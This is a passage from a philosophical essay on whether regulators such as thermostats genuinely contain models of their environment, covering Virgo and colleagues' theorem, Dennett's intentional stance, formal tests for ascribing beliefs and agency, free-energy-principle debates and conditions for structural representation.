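where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If the beliefs rule out a reading altogether, the first set is empty and the condition holds automatically.

The proof starts from a regulating set R and defines B(x) as the set of environment states y for which the pair (x, y) is in R. If the regulator is in state x and the environment is in a state y in B(x), then (x, y) is in R. Because the system never leaves R, the pair one step later, (x′, y′), is also in R, so y′ is in B(x′). Every state that the careful reasoner would still consider possible is therefore in B(x′), as consistency requires. The argument also works in reverse, so a consistent map of this type always corresponds to a set that the system never leaves.

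Since R lies inside G, every situation that the regulator considers possible is a success, so the observer can interpret the regulator as believing that it is meeting its goal. Since R is not empty, at least one internal state has beliefs that are not absurd. A regulator is therefore good, in Virgo and colleagues' sense, exactly when an observer can interpret it as updating its beliefs consistently and always believing that it is succeeding.

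Even when the good set concerns the regulator's own condition, the beliefs are about its surroundings. So an animal that keeps its temperature safe would have a model of its environment, at least for an observer. Virgo and colleagues call this a version of having a model. They grant that it might count only as being a model, in the terms that *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* applies to the governor, because the model they describe belongs partly to the observer.

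The proof is short because the beliefs are just the regulating set described in another way. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this, and a small example makes it easier to judge what the new description adds.

### One thermostat with different beliefs

Suppose a thermostat controls a room whose temperature is always a whole number of degrees. At each step the room gains a degree if the heater is on and loses one if it is off. A sensor then reports whether the new temperature is at least 21. If it is, the thermostat turns the heater off. Otherwise, it turns the heater on. The observer counts any temperature from 19 to 22 as good.

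There are eight combinations of switch and temperature in the good range. Two of them lead straight out of it, since a heater that is on at 22 takes the room to 23, and one that is off at 19 lets it fall to 18. The other six lead only to one another:

| Now | One step later |
|---|---|
| on, 19 | on, 20 |
| on, 20 | off, 21 |
| on, 21 | off, 22 |
| off, 20 | on, 19 |
| off, 21 | on, 20 |
| off, 22 | off, 21 |

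These six make up the largest regulating set. Under this set, a thermostat that is on counts as believing that the room is at 19, 20 or 21, and one that is off counts as believing that it is at 20, 21 or 22.

We can check that these beliefs update consistently. If the thermostat is on, its heating should take the room to 20, 21 or 22. If the sensor then reads below 21, a person would conclude that the room is at exactly 20. The thermostat stays on, however, and the belief that goes with "on" is that the room is at 19, 20 or 21. On this interpretation, the exact temperature is lost in the update, which the definition allows. The thermostat has only two internal states, so it cannot store the extra information.

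The observer could instead choose a smaller regulating set that contains only (on, 20) and (off, 21), which lead to each other forever. The thermostat itself is unchanged, but on this interpretation its knowledge and expectations are exact. It believes that the room is at 20 degrees when it is on and at 21 when it is off. While it is on, it expects 21 degrees at the next step, whereas on the first interpretation it was prepared for 20, 21 or 22.

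The choice of interpretation even affects whether the thermostat makes mistakes. Suppose the room starts at 19 with the heater on. On the first interpretation, the thermostat's belief is true and remains true. On the second, it wrongly believes that the room is at 20 and expects 21 at the next step. The room reaches only 20, so the sensor gives a reading that the thermostat's beliefs had ruled out. The thermostat stays on, so it still believes that the room is at 20, now correctly. An observer who knew that the room had started at 19 would have a good reason to avoid the second interpretation, because 19 lies outside the smaller regulating set. But that reason comes from the observer's knowledge of the room, and the switch is in the same position on either interpretation.

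The beliefs also depend on the good range, and a wider range makes them less certain. If the owner is content with anything from 10 to 30 degrees, the largest regulating set gives "on" the belief that the room is between 10 and 29, and "off" the belief that it is between 11 and 30.

The beliefs don't have to be about temperature, either. The same switch could run a pump, so that a tank gains a litre of water at each step when the pump is on and loses a litre when it is off. A float would signal whether the tank holds at least 21 litres. The switch would control the water as well as it controls the room, so an observer could interpret "on" as the belief that the tank holds 20 litres. This interpretation is available even while the thermostat is on a living-room wall, because the theorem requires only that the device would succeed if someone connected it to the tank. Virgo and colleagues accept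 this, saying that the environment in the theorem need not be the one the regulator is actually in.

There is still a limit to what an observer can attribute. If an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, so that it turns on when the room is warm and off when it is cool, the room leaves the range from 19 to 22 within three steps from any starting point. No regulating set exists for that range, so the observer can't attribute a consistent set of beliefs under which the thermostat always succeeds in keeping the room within it. The observer could attribute a different goal, such as making the room as hot as possible, but once the goal is fixed, the observer can't choose whether the thermostat meets it.

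### Doorstops and detectives

The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which Virgo and colleagues use as an example of a regulator with a trivial model. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer can attribute only one belief to it, that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. The world never leaves that set, so the belief always remains consistent. The set may be very complicated, perhaps involving draughts and hinges, but the doorstop stays the same whatever happens within the set. Virgo and colleagues do not think we need to take such beliefs seriously.

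At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues put a detective who suspects five people, finds that two of them have alibis, and goes to question the other three. The beliefs that the theorem attributes to her should change with each discovery, and what she does next depends on them. They call such a person highly "intertwined" with her environment. They expect many systems to lie between the doorstop and the detective, including Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's simulated agent, but they don't offer a way to measure where each one falls.

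The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. With the range from 19 to 22, its model is not quite trivial, because "on" and "off" go with different beliefs. On the broad interpretation, though, the switch only rules out one of the four temperatures. If the observer counts every temperature as good, the set of all combinations is a regulating set, and the thermostat can then have the same belief whether it is on or off, that the room could be at any temperature.

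Conant and Ashby thought their theorem meant that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues do not draw this lesson from their own theorem, because a regulator can be designed without one. Someone who cuts a wedge of wood to hold a door open has made a good regulator, and would gain nothing by first working out the wedge's beliefs.

An observer who wants to apply the theorem has three choices to make:

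- which system to treat as the agent, and where its boundary lies
- what the agent is trying to do
- how it is to be interpreted as achieving this.

An observer could treat the room as the agent and the thermostat as its environment, because the definition of a good regulator treats the regulator and its environment almost symmetrically. Baltieri and colleagues could have made the same swap with the engine. The agent's goal determines the good set, and the account of how it achieves that goal determines the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues doubt that any of these is an inherent property of a system.

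They do suggest that one might remove the observer by studying every possible choice together. We can do a small part of this by hand for the thermostat. If we keep the boundary, the room and the range from 19 to 22, there are nine regulating sets. All nine include (on, 20) and (off, 21), because the system ends up alternating between those two from any starting point in the largest set. So on every interpretation of this type, a thermostat that is on considers 20 degrees possible and rules out 22, and one that is off considers 21 possible and rules out 19. An observer who has settled what the thermostat is for cannot change these facts by choosing a different regulating set, but the facts amount to very little knowledge of the room.

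## Is the model in the system or only in the description?

An observer can attribute either exact or vague beliefs to the same thermostat without changing anything in it. If this means the thermostat's beliefs exist only in the observer's description, we need to explain why the same isn't true of the woman who expects frost. Daniel Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that belief depends on interpretation and is still objective. In his view, we can discern beliefs only by adopting a certain strategy for predicting behaviour, but whether the strategy works is not up to us.

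### From a thermostat to a believer

Dennett compares three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery, though this fails if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, the woman has heard the forecast and wants a warm room, so you predict that she will light the fire.

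For Dennett, if this strategy reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, that system is a believer in the fullest sense. But the strategy works, up to a point, on almost anything. He describes a clam as staying shut until it is convinced that danger has passed, and apple trees as cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told him that lightning wants the best path to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Dennett therefore needs a way to distinguish lightning from people, and he looks for one by imagining improvements to a thermostat.

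A plain thermostat's states aren't about heat in particular, since the same switch could also run a pump. Dennett imagines adding an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell the device how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. An observer who interprets the device as measuring water now has to find something in a tank that corresponds to the shivering people and to Winnipeg. As Dennett adds more, fewer interpretations fit, until only one is left in practice, though never in principle. The improved device would also register being moved from a boiler to a water tank, whereas a plain thermostat would carry on as before.

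Dennett doesn't think real belief begins at any particular moment in this process. The example counts against a sharp boundary, but it also leaves the observer fewer interpretations to choose from than the plain thermostat did, because the number of interpretations that fit a device depends on how it is built and connected.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. He admitted that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, but thought such a simple case would clarify what we do when we ascribe beliefs to anything. In his *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he added that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories. He thought that demanding a definition of belief that gives an answer in every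 conceivable situation would needlessly destroy a useful concept.

John Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a piece of metal on a wall is not even a candidate for belief. He later distinguished a person's own intentionality (the way beliefs and desires are about things) from two lesser cases. A printed sentence is about frost only because people use it that way. A lawn that we call "thirsty" isn't about anything, but behaves in some ways like a thirsty creature. For Searle, the thermostat is like the lawn. It would lose nothing if we stopped ascribing beliefs to it, whereas the woman's belief would be about frost even if nobody ever interpreted her.

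Searle can give a good regress argument here. If a creature had beliefs only because someone interpreted it, the interpreter, who must also have beliefs, would need another interpreter, and so on without end. His own position is less helpful about the improved thermostat, because he thinks intentionality depends on the causal powers of brains but doesn't say how we could recognise those powers in something else. Dennett can stop the regress differently, by saying that someone who takes the intentional stance finds a pattern that would be there anyway.

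### Patterns that shorten a description

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever discovers that description. His example is a rectangle of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. But if the rows consist of ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, with a few misprints, it is shorter to describe the pattern once and list the exceptions.

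The misprints show why this last condition matters. It takes about 10 bits to say which of 900 dots is wrong. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, the nine exceptions cost about 90 bits, which is a large saving. If 25 per cent are wrong, the 225 exceptions cost about 2,250 bits, which is much worse than the full list. A better code would still save something. When each dot has a probability p of being wrong, the best code needs on average about

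900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits to record the misprints. At 25 per cent this is 730 bits, so even with a few more to describe the stripes there is a saving. At 50 per cent it is 900, and the pattern has gone. Someone who knew only the first code would have said that there was no pattern at 25 per cent, and would have been wrong.

A language could give one chosen jumble of dots a one-letter name, but Dennett points out that it must also be able to describe every other possible rectangle. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ rectangles, so most of the names would need about 900 bits. The choice of language still affects how long a description is, but never by more than the length of a fixed set of instructions for translating one general language into another. That difference may decide a close case with 900 dots, but it matters less as the data grow.

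Dennett thinks beliefs are patterns of this kind in what people do. In *True Believers*, he imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics. A woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner. An ordinary person can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it and perhaps a bottle of wine. The Martians can predict this too, but only by following every particle of the car and driver through the traffic. If they don't know about beliefs and desires, the ordinary person's success will look miraculous to them.

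The thermostat shows that giving a shorter description isn't quite enough to justify talk of beliefs. Saying that it "wants" a warm room and "believes" that the room is cold is much shorter than recording every time the switch moved. But "on below 19.5 degrees, off above 20.5" is just as short and doesn't mention beliefs. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests that talk of beliefs should also group cases that no single mechanism does. An animal may seek food in many ways, each set off by something different. No single mechanism is likely to cover just those cases, but we can group them by what the animal wants and thinks. By this standard the thermostat doesn't need beliefs, because one mechanism covers everything it does. But the woman may light a fire, wrap a pipe, bring in seedlings and leave a party early, and the simplest thing these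 actions have in common is that she expects frost.

Dennett and Bennett together give a reasonable account of when we should ascribe an expectation, but it doesn't establish that the creature contains a model. A robot that looks up its answers in a table could show the same pattern of behaviour as one that calculates them. Dennett could accept this, since he looks for the pattern in what an agent observably does. He contrasts his view with Jerry Fodor's, which was that the pattern must in the end consist of structures in the brain, something like sentences in a language of thought.

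### The rock and the wall

Vladimir Nesov remarked that even a rock is a model of the universe under the right interpretation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made a similar but more careful argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he argued that every ordinary object goes through the steps of every finite computation. Suppose a thermostat was on at noon, off at one, and on again at two and three. A rock in the sun is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so call its states at those times r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define "on" as being in r₁, r₃ or r₄, and "off" as being in r₂, then the rock was on and off at the same times as the thermostat. The laws of physics took the rock from each state to the next, so the sequence was no accident.

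Searle similarly argued that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program of the time. He concluded that whether something computes is relative to an observer. If he is right, an internal model that consists of a computation also seems to exist only relative to an observer.

The philosopher David Chalmers answered in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a real implementation must also match what would have happened under different conditions. If the room had been warm at noon, the thermostat would have been off. For the rock, "off" is defined only as the state it was in at one o'clock, which gives no reason to think the rock would have been in that state at noon if the room had been warm.

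Chalmers saw that this was not quite enough. For a computation that takes no inputs, an object needs only a clock that goes reliably through different states and a dial that someone could have set differently at the start. We can then label each combination of clock time and dial setting however we like, so that the object satisfies all the conditions about what would have happened. Chalmers therefore also required that separate parts of the computation correspond to separate parts of the object, and that these parts affect one another as the computation requires.

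Tyler Millhouse (2021) proposes another test, which measures how hard it is to interpret the object as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation. For the thermostat, the program can be as short as "a closed switch means on". For the rock, the program has to list which physical state counts as what at each hour, so it keeps growing for as long as we watch. All the information about the thermostat's history is in that list, and the rock supplies only a series of different states.

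These replies rule out the rock, but they help less with models than with computation. A computation doesn't have to be about anything, so Chalmers needed only to show that an object's states follow one another in the right way. But a model has to be a model of something. An observer can interpret the same switch as tracking degrees in a room or litres in a tank, and both interpretations correctly predict what it would do after every possible reading. They also use the same parts, and neither takes a longer program, so we can't choose between them by studying the switch. We can point out that its sensor is in a room, or that someone made it to control heating, but those are facts about its surroundings and its past. Conditions about what would have happened also don't rule out a lookup table, which can contain an answer for every input in advance.

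### A choice that isn't arbitrary

A description can depend on someone's choice without being arbitrary. A village may be three miles from the station by road, two by footpath, and a mile and a half in a straight line. All three are correct answers to "how far is it?", so you have to choose which you mean. But you can't shorten the road by wanting it to be shorter, and "one mile" is wrong whichever you choose. You may also have good reasons for your choice. If you are driving, for example, you need the distance by road. The rock is different because its description is made to fit afterwards, as if you wrote the numbers on a tape measure after measuring.

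Dennett gives a similar example in *Real Patterns*. He defines the centre of population of the United States as the point with as many inhabitants to the north as to the south, and as many to the east as to the west. Nobody has to use this definition. But although Dennett doesn't know where the point is, he is quite sure it lies west of where it was ten years earlier. He also defines the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. This point is just as precisely defined, and its position is just as much a matter of fact, but it is hard to imagine a use for it.

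For this reason we need to know how much an observer's choice determines, not just that the observer made one. For example, once the thermostat's owner had chosen a range of good temperatures, some of the device's supposed beliefs were the same whichever regulating set the observer used. Several researchers have tried to replace Dennett's informal strategy with a test that makes the choices explicit.

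### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg, in *Agents and Devices* (2018), use Bayes' rule to compare two kinds of description. They describe a device directly by what it does in response to each input, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. After watching a system's behaviour, they calculate

P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)].

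Suppose a mouse runs through a maze with eight forks and takes the turn that leads to the cheese at each one. If the mouse is a device, it might be following a fixed list of lefts and rights. There are 2⁸ = 256 such lists, and if they are equally likely, the probability of this run is 1/256. If the mouse is an agent, it might want to reach any of four places by the shortest route. If these goals are equally likely and only wanting the cheese would produce this run, the probability is 1/4. Starting from even odds, we should now think the mouse is 64 times as likely to be an agent as a device.

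But we could add another device to our list, one that turns towards the stronger smell at every fork, and give it half the probability assigned to devices. The probability of the run, if the mouse is a device, is then just over a half. The odds change from 64 to 1 in favour of an agent to about 2 to 1 against, although the mouse has done nothing different. It would help to put the cheese behind a wire screen at the end of a blind alley, so that a mouse has to turn away from the smell to reach it. Better data can therefore correct a bad guess about the odds, but someone still has to decide which goals and devices to consider, and how probable each was beforehand. The test also can't distinguish a mouse that works out its route from one with a stored list of the best turn for every goal, because it would count both as agents.

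Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine a machine's internal states instead. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which one sees only signs of the world's true state.) They assume that we already know how each input changes the machine. As in the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, an interpretation map gives each internal state a belief, but here the belief is a set of probabilities for a hidden condition of the world. The interpretation passes their test if these probabilities always change as Bayes' rule requires and the machine's output is always the best action given the probabilities and a stated set of rewards.

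In one of their examples, the internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. Whenever m is at least 0.1188, the machine produces output 2, and an input of 1 then changes m to

9/5 − 72/(5m + 60).

If m is 0.5, this gives 0.648. The formula doesn't look much like reasoning. But suppose that the world is in one of two conditions, and that m is the probability of the first. In the interpretation that Biehl and Virgo supply, after output 2 the first condition remains with probability 0.5, and the second changes into the first with probability 0.4. The new probability of the first is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45. An input of 1 has a probability of 0.9 in the first condition and 0.4 in the second, so Bayes' rule gives

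(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

The two calculations agree for every value of m in this range. If the machine had used 70 instead of 72, this interpretation would have failed, so the test can reject a proposed set of beliefs.

The test checks for consistency rather than truth. The two conditions need not exist anywhere, and the machine never receives the rewards. Biehl and Virgo point out that a machine with the wrong model of its surroundings can still reason consistently from it. The observer chooses what to count as the machine and what the hidden conditions and rewards are. A pass is impressive only when the interpretation could easily have failed, and some choices make the test too easy. If the observer supposes that the world has only one condition and that every action earns the same reward, there is nothing to learn and no way to act badly, so any machine passes.

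McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, use only outward behaviour, but suppose the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer attributes to the system an imagined environment and a goal, which is to make some event happen at least once. An attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises its chance of achieving the goal in that environment.

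McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution. If the system's behaviour involves no randomness, some attribution makes that behaviour the only correct one. We can say that the system believes it will fail for ever if it does anything other than what it does. On this interpretation, a thermostat comes on below 20 degrees because it believes that staying off would make it fail for ever. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an explanation would ever be useful, but it is consistent. It also shows that Chalmers's condition does little to limit which beliefs we can ascribe, because the observer here already knows everything the system would do.

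Another of their examples shows how different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behavior. A system acts once, with a 90% chance of success, but can't tell whether it succeeded. Action A would bring a second success if the first attempt succeeded, while action B would bring a first success if it failed. Since one success is enough, the system should always choose B. An observer could conclude that it is convinced its first attempt failed, or that it thinks the attempt probably succeeded and has no use for another success. Nothing the system does can show which interpretation is right, although they attribute opposite expectations to it.

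In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor and colleagues question whether a method like that of Orseau, McGill and Legg can separate agents from other things in principle, since it assumes that we already have well-defined classes of each. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a fact about the system alone, but the comparison still has value because we often have sensible hypotheses to compare. McGregor and colleagues leave the observer to choose among all the permissible attributions, and acknowledge that they can't say which are better. They suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and other resources. An attribution that fits a creature's delays and mistakes as well as its successes would be harder to find by accident.

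### Inference everywhere

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, attributes something like belief on a much larger scale. It implies that anything that persists as a distinct thing can be described as inferring the causes of its sensations. The mathematics divides the world into states inside the thing, states outside it, and a boundary called a Markov blanket. If you know the state of the blanket, then learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside:

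p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

The inside and the outside still affect each other through the blanket, so under suitable conditions the average state of one corresponds to an average state of the other. An observer can then treat the inside as holding an estimate of what is outside.

In *Living models or life modelled?* (2020), Thomas van Es objected that this confuses the models scientists use to understand organisms with the models organisms might use to get around. He accepts the principle as a tool for scientists, but thinks that reading its models into living things produces far too many models and makes the idea trivial. Even if an organism did contain the mechanisms that the mathematics describes, he argues, their states would only vary along with the world without representing it.

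Bruineberg and colleagues made a related complaint in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). A statistician may use a Markov blanket to find which variables are worth studying, even if no real boundary exists. Others use the term for an actual boundary, such as the one between a cell and its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues call the first a Pearl blanket, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the second a Friston blanket. They object when someone shows that a system has a Pearl blanket and then draws conclusions that require a Friston blanket.

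Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2024), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that nobody has confused the map with the territory. They argue that scientists have a model of the whole system, in which one part of the system tracks another. They call this model a map of a part of the territory "that behaves as if it were a map". They say they need not assume that a thing literally performs inference, though they mention that stronger views are available. By "representation" they mean only that one thing estimates the statistics of another.

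This answers the charge of confusion but makes the claim much weaker. Ramstead and colleagues accept that, in what they call a very trivial sense, everything that is coupled to something else has a model of it. A cellar's temperature rises and falls with the street's, so in this sense the cellar has a model of the street. They also say the boundary is symmetrical, so a thing's surroundings model it as much as it models them. The woman then expects the frost only in the sense that the weather outside also expects her. This is very close to what van Es meant by too many models.

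Ramstead and colleagues also argue that the principle gives the best possible model of a system for someone with limited knowledge. They derive it from the principle of maximum entropy, the rule that we should assume no more than the evidence requires. But that rule applies to the scientist who is modeling the system. To reach a conclusion about the system itself, they assume that it models its surroundings in the same optimal way, which is what their critics want them to show.

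According to Friston, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues in *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that we can find generative models and probabilistic inference in a brain only by idealising it, much as physicists idealise when they calculate as if a surface had no friction. Friston partly disagrees in his reply, *The Physics of ‘As If’*, posted by January 2026. He says that "as if" expresses a mathematical equivalence. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, and Friston claims that this describes its motion exactly at that scale, though someone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. He thinks the activity of large populations of neurons can likewise be described exactly as inference.

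If Friston is right, calling the activity inference is accurate but leaves out some details, which is more like omitting the craters than pretending that there is no friction. But if the equations for neurons are equivalent to equations for inference, they describe neurons that infer nothing equally well. Similarly, the delayed heater's rule could be written with or without a forecast, and that did not tell us whether the heater made forecasts. Friston has a good answer to the charge that his description is false, but its exactness doesn't show that the brain contains and uses a model.

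Pezzulo and Sims (2021), in *Modelling ourselves*, trace much of this dispute to different ideas of what a representation is. Someone who requires only an inner variable, separated from what it stands for, will find representations wherever there is a Markov blanket. They will find fewer if they also require the variable to be useful before an event or in its absence. The mathematics doesn't determine which requirements to adopt.

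### Being a model and having one

Pezzulo and Sims give examples of how something could *be* a model without having one. In the human visual system, one pathway deals mainly with what an object is and another with where it is, which suits a world where the same object can turn up in different places. Evolution may have built this division into the anatomy, so the brain could embody this fact about the world without consulting anything to discover it. Similarly, some machines with no motor or computer can walk down a slope because the shape of their legs suits gravity. Kennaway would probably class these machines with his hammer.

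*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, a reply to Bruineberg and colleagues by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, with Tomasz Korbak and Alexander Tschantz, uses the distinction between being and having a model. They agree that treating a scientific tool as a discovery about the world is a mistake, but think a sharp division between tool and discovery hides the useful positions in between. A scientist may begin with a Markov blanket as a convenience and then add details, such as how a cell produces its own membrane, until the account makes specific claims about what causes what. Seth and his colleagues think having a model also comes in degrees. Their test is whether the claim leads to new predictions.

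This test works well on the easy cases. Saying that the cellar has a model of the street adds nothing to what we could learn from the thickness of the wall. But if we say that the woman has a model of what frost does, we can predict that she will change several plans at once when a neighbour tells her that cold air collects at the bottom of her garden. She will move the seedlings from there but leave the ones by the house, even if she has never done either before. We couldn't predict this from a rule that makes her light a fire at the word "frost".

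Dennett's Martians make the test harder to apply. They could predict from physics alone that she would move the seedlings, so the claim that she has a model would give them no new predictions. It would be odd if she had a model when her neighbours observed her but not when the Martians did. Although a prediction's success depends on her, its novelty depends on what the observer already knew. So the test gives scientists a reason to believe that a system has a model, but passing it can't be what having a model consists in. To explain why one remark about cold air changed her plans for some seedlings and not others, the Martians would have to find out how the remark combined with what was already in her head.

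## What inner organisation would make a model genuine?

If the Martians opened the woman's head, they might find a state that was caused by the forecast and led her to light the fire. They would still need a reason to say that this state represents the frost, since it could be just another causal link between the radio and the fire. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey called the general form of this demand the job description challenge. Anyone who claims that an inner state is a representation must say what it does as a representation that a mere causal link would not do.

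Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, explains the demand with an example about kidneys. A physiologist who said that kidneys use representations to filter blood could give a good account of the hormones and the filtering, and we would still wonder where the representations came in. On Morgan's reading, Ramsey takes three features of the everyday notion of representation as central. A representation is about something, it can be wrong, and what it is about affects what it causes. A road map has these features because people read it, but an inner representation has to have them without a reader, because a reader inside the head would need representations too.

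### Indicators and firing pins

The simplest candidates are indicators, states that vary reliably with something else. Fred Dretske, who developed the best-known theory of them, at first said that a state V indicates a condition T only if P(T|V) = 1. He later required only, roughly, that P(T|V) be greater than P(T). Suppose frost comes on one night in ten, but on six in ten nights after a clear sky at dusk. A clear sky then indicates frost in the weaker sense, because 0.6 is greater than 0.1.

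Dretske held that a state represents something only if natural selection, learning or a designer recruited the state because it indicates that thing. The level of the sea indicates where the moon is but does not represent it, because nothing recruited it for that reason. His theory is often applied to a cell in the frog's visual system that fires when a fly passes and makes the frog snap. The cell also fires at small pellets, so one could say that it means "fly or pellet" and is never wrong. On Dretske's view it means "fly", because selection connected it to the tongue for catching flies.

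Ramsey calls such states receptors and thinks they fail his challenge even when something has recruited them. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, compares them to the firing pin of a gun. The pin's position indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, and gunsmiths include it for that reason, but nobody thinks a gun contains a representation of its trigger. The metal strip in a thermostat seems no different. It allows the temperature of the room to switch the heater, and once we know that, calling it a representation explains nothing more. Ramsey believes much of neuroscience and neural network research has found only receptors. If he is right, these fields explain behaviour without representations, though researchers still use the word.

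### Four conditions taken from maps

Ramsey allows that an inner state could meet his challenge by working as a map or a model does. Philosophers call such states structural representations, because they represent by sharing relations with what they represent. If one village lies between two others, its dot lies between their dots. More exactly, some function f matches the parts of the map to places in such a way that, for any two parts a and b,

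V(a, b) ↔ H(f(a), f(b)),

where V is a relation on the map and H is a relation on the ground. The two relations can be of different kinds. On a sea chart, for example, darker blue may correspond to deeper water.

Matches of this sort are easy to find, so something more is needed. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, sets out four conditions that the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski drew from ordinary maps:

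- the representation shares structure with its target
- the system can exploit this shared structure to guide what it does
- the representation can be decoupled, which means that the system can use it when nothing connects it causally to the target
- the system can detect when the representation is wrong.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, say that for a system to exploit a structure, the match between representation and target must itself be a cause of the system's success, so that changing how good the match is would change how well the system does. Their example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that contains "place cells", each of which fires when the rat is in a particular area. Cells for nearby places tend to fire together. If experimenters could distort this pattern for a maze the rat had already learned, the rat should find food less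 often the more they distorted it.

One could object that such an experiment changes only the brain, so the cause is the pattern in the brain rather than its match with the maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the pattern determines where the rat goes, but whether it finds food also depends on the maze. If someone rebuilt the maze to suit the distorted pattern, the rat would do as well as before. They add that a closer match helps only up to a point, since a map with every detail of the country would take too long to use.

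Nicholas Shea is stricter and says that in a structural representation, a relation between the parts must itself represent a relation between the things they stand for. Heemskerk and Piccinini illustrate this in *Predication as Structural Representation* with contour lines, whose closeness represents how steep a hill is. Artiga explains in *Understanding Structural Representations* that for Shea, some component of the system must also respond to the relation between the parts.

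Some matches in the brain may not meet this requirement. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. This may be only because short connections use less energy. If so, Artiga points out, one could move the cells around without changing their connections and the animal would see as well as before. Place cells, by contrast, are no more likely to stand for nearby places if they sit side by side, but the joint firing of place cells does reflect how near places are to each other. Before a rat sets off, the cells for its route often fire in the order in which it will pass the places. Shea supposes that the rat chooses the route with the shortest sequence. Some part of its brain would then have to compare the sequences, which would meet his requirement.

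### Using a model when its target is absent

To explain decoupling, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe two people crossing a city. One has walked the route many times and turns left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other is new to the city and follows satellite navigation. The streets and landmarks control the first walker's choices, whereas the second walker's depend largely on a map stored in the device. A stored map can also be used to plan a trip for next month, or one that nobody will ever make, in which case no state involved in the planning can be a reaction to the trip.

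Rick Grush built a theory of the mind on this possibility in *The emulation theory of representation* (2004). When you reach for a cup, signals from your arm take time to reach your brain. Grush proposed that the brain sends a copy of each command to an emulator, a circuit that responds much as the arm does. The emulator can therefore predict the arm's signals before they arrive. So far, it resembles a Smith predictor. But the brain can also hold back the real command and run the emulator alone, which is how Grush explains our ability to imagine a movement without making it.

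The delayed heater, which adds the present temperature and the warmth already on its way, could become an emulator with a small change. It would need to test commands on a copy of its sum without carrying them out. With the room at 18 degrees and no commands waiting, it could then calculate that one command of 2 degrees brings the room to 20 at step 3, while two commands of 1 degree bring it to 19 at step 3 and 20 at step 4. An engineer could set the device to choose the gentler plan. The original heater cannot compare plans because its sum includes only the commands it has actually given.

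A model that runs by itself can become inaccurate, so Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect real systems to combine models with detectors. The model predicts what the detectors will register, and any mismatch measures the model's error.

Here are the four conditions applied to the controllers discussed so far and to a navigator with a map. The heater included is the version that stores its sum.

| System | Shared structure | Guidance of action | Decoupling | Error detection |
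|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes. The strip bends further as the room gets warmer. | No. The heater needs only a contact that is open or closed. | No. The strip follows the present temperature. | No. Nothing in the device checks the strip. |
| Watt governor | Yes. The arms swing further out as the engine speeds up. | Doubtful. The valve follows the arms by degrees, but other positions would do if each gave the right opening. | No. The engine drives the arms all the time. | No. If the drive slips, the arms droop and nothing corrects them. |
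| Delayed heater | Yes. The sum adds up commands as the room will add up their warmth. | Yes. If it left out one of the waiting commands, the room would overshoot. | Partly. The sum concerns the room two steps ahead, but the device cannot try out commands. | Only if an engineer adds the part that compares each sum with the later temperature. |
| Navigator with a map | Yes. The dots lie in the same arrangement as the towns. | Yes. If the map distorts the distances, she may choose the longer road. | Yes. She can plan the journey at home. | Yes. If a bridge on the map turns out not to exist, she can correct the map. |

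Bechtel uses a weaker standard than this and counts the governor's arms as a representation. The conditions also make the heater an intermediate case, which fits the two engineers' disagreement about whether it makes a forecast.

### A difference of degree

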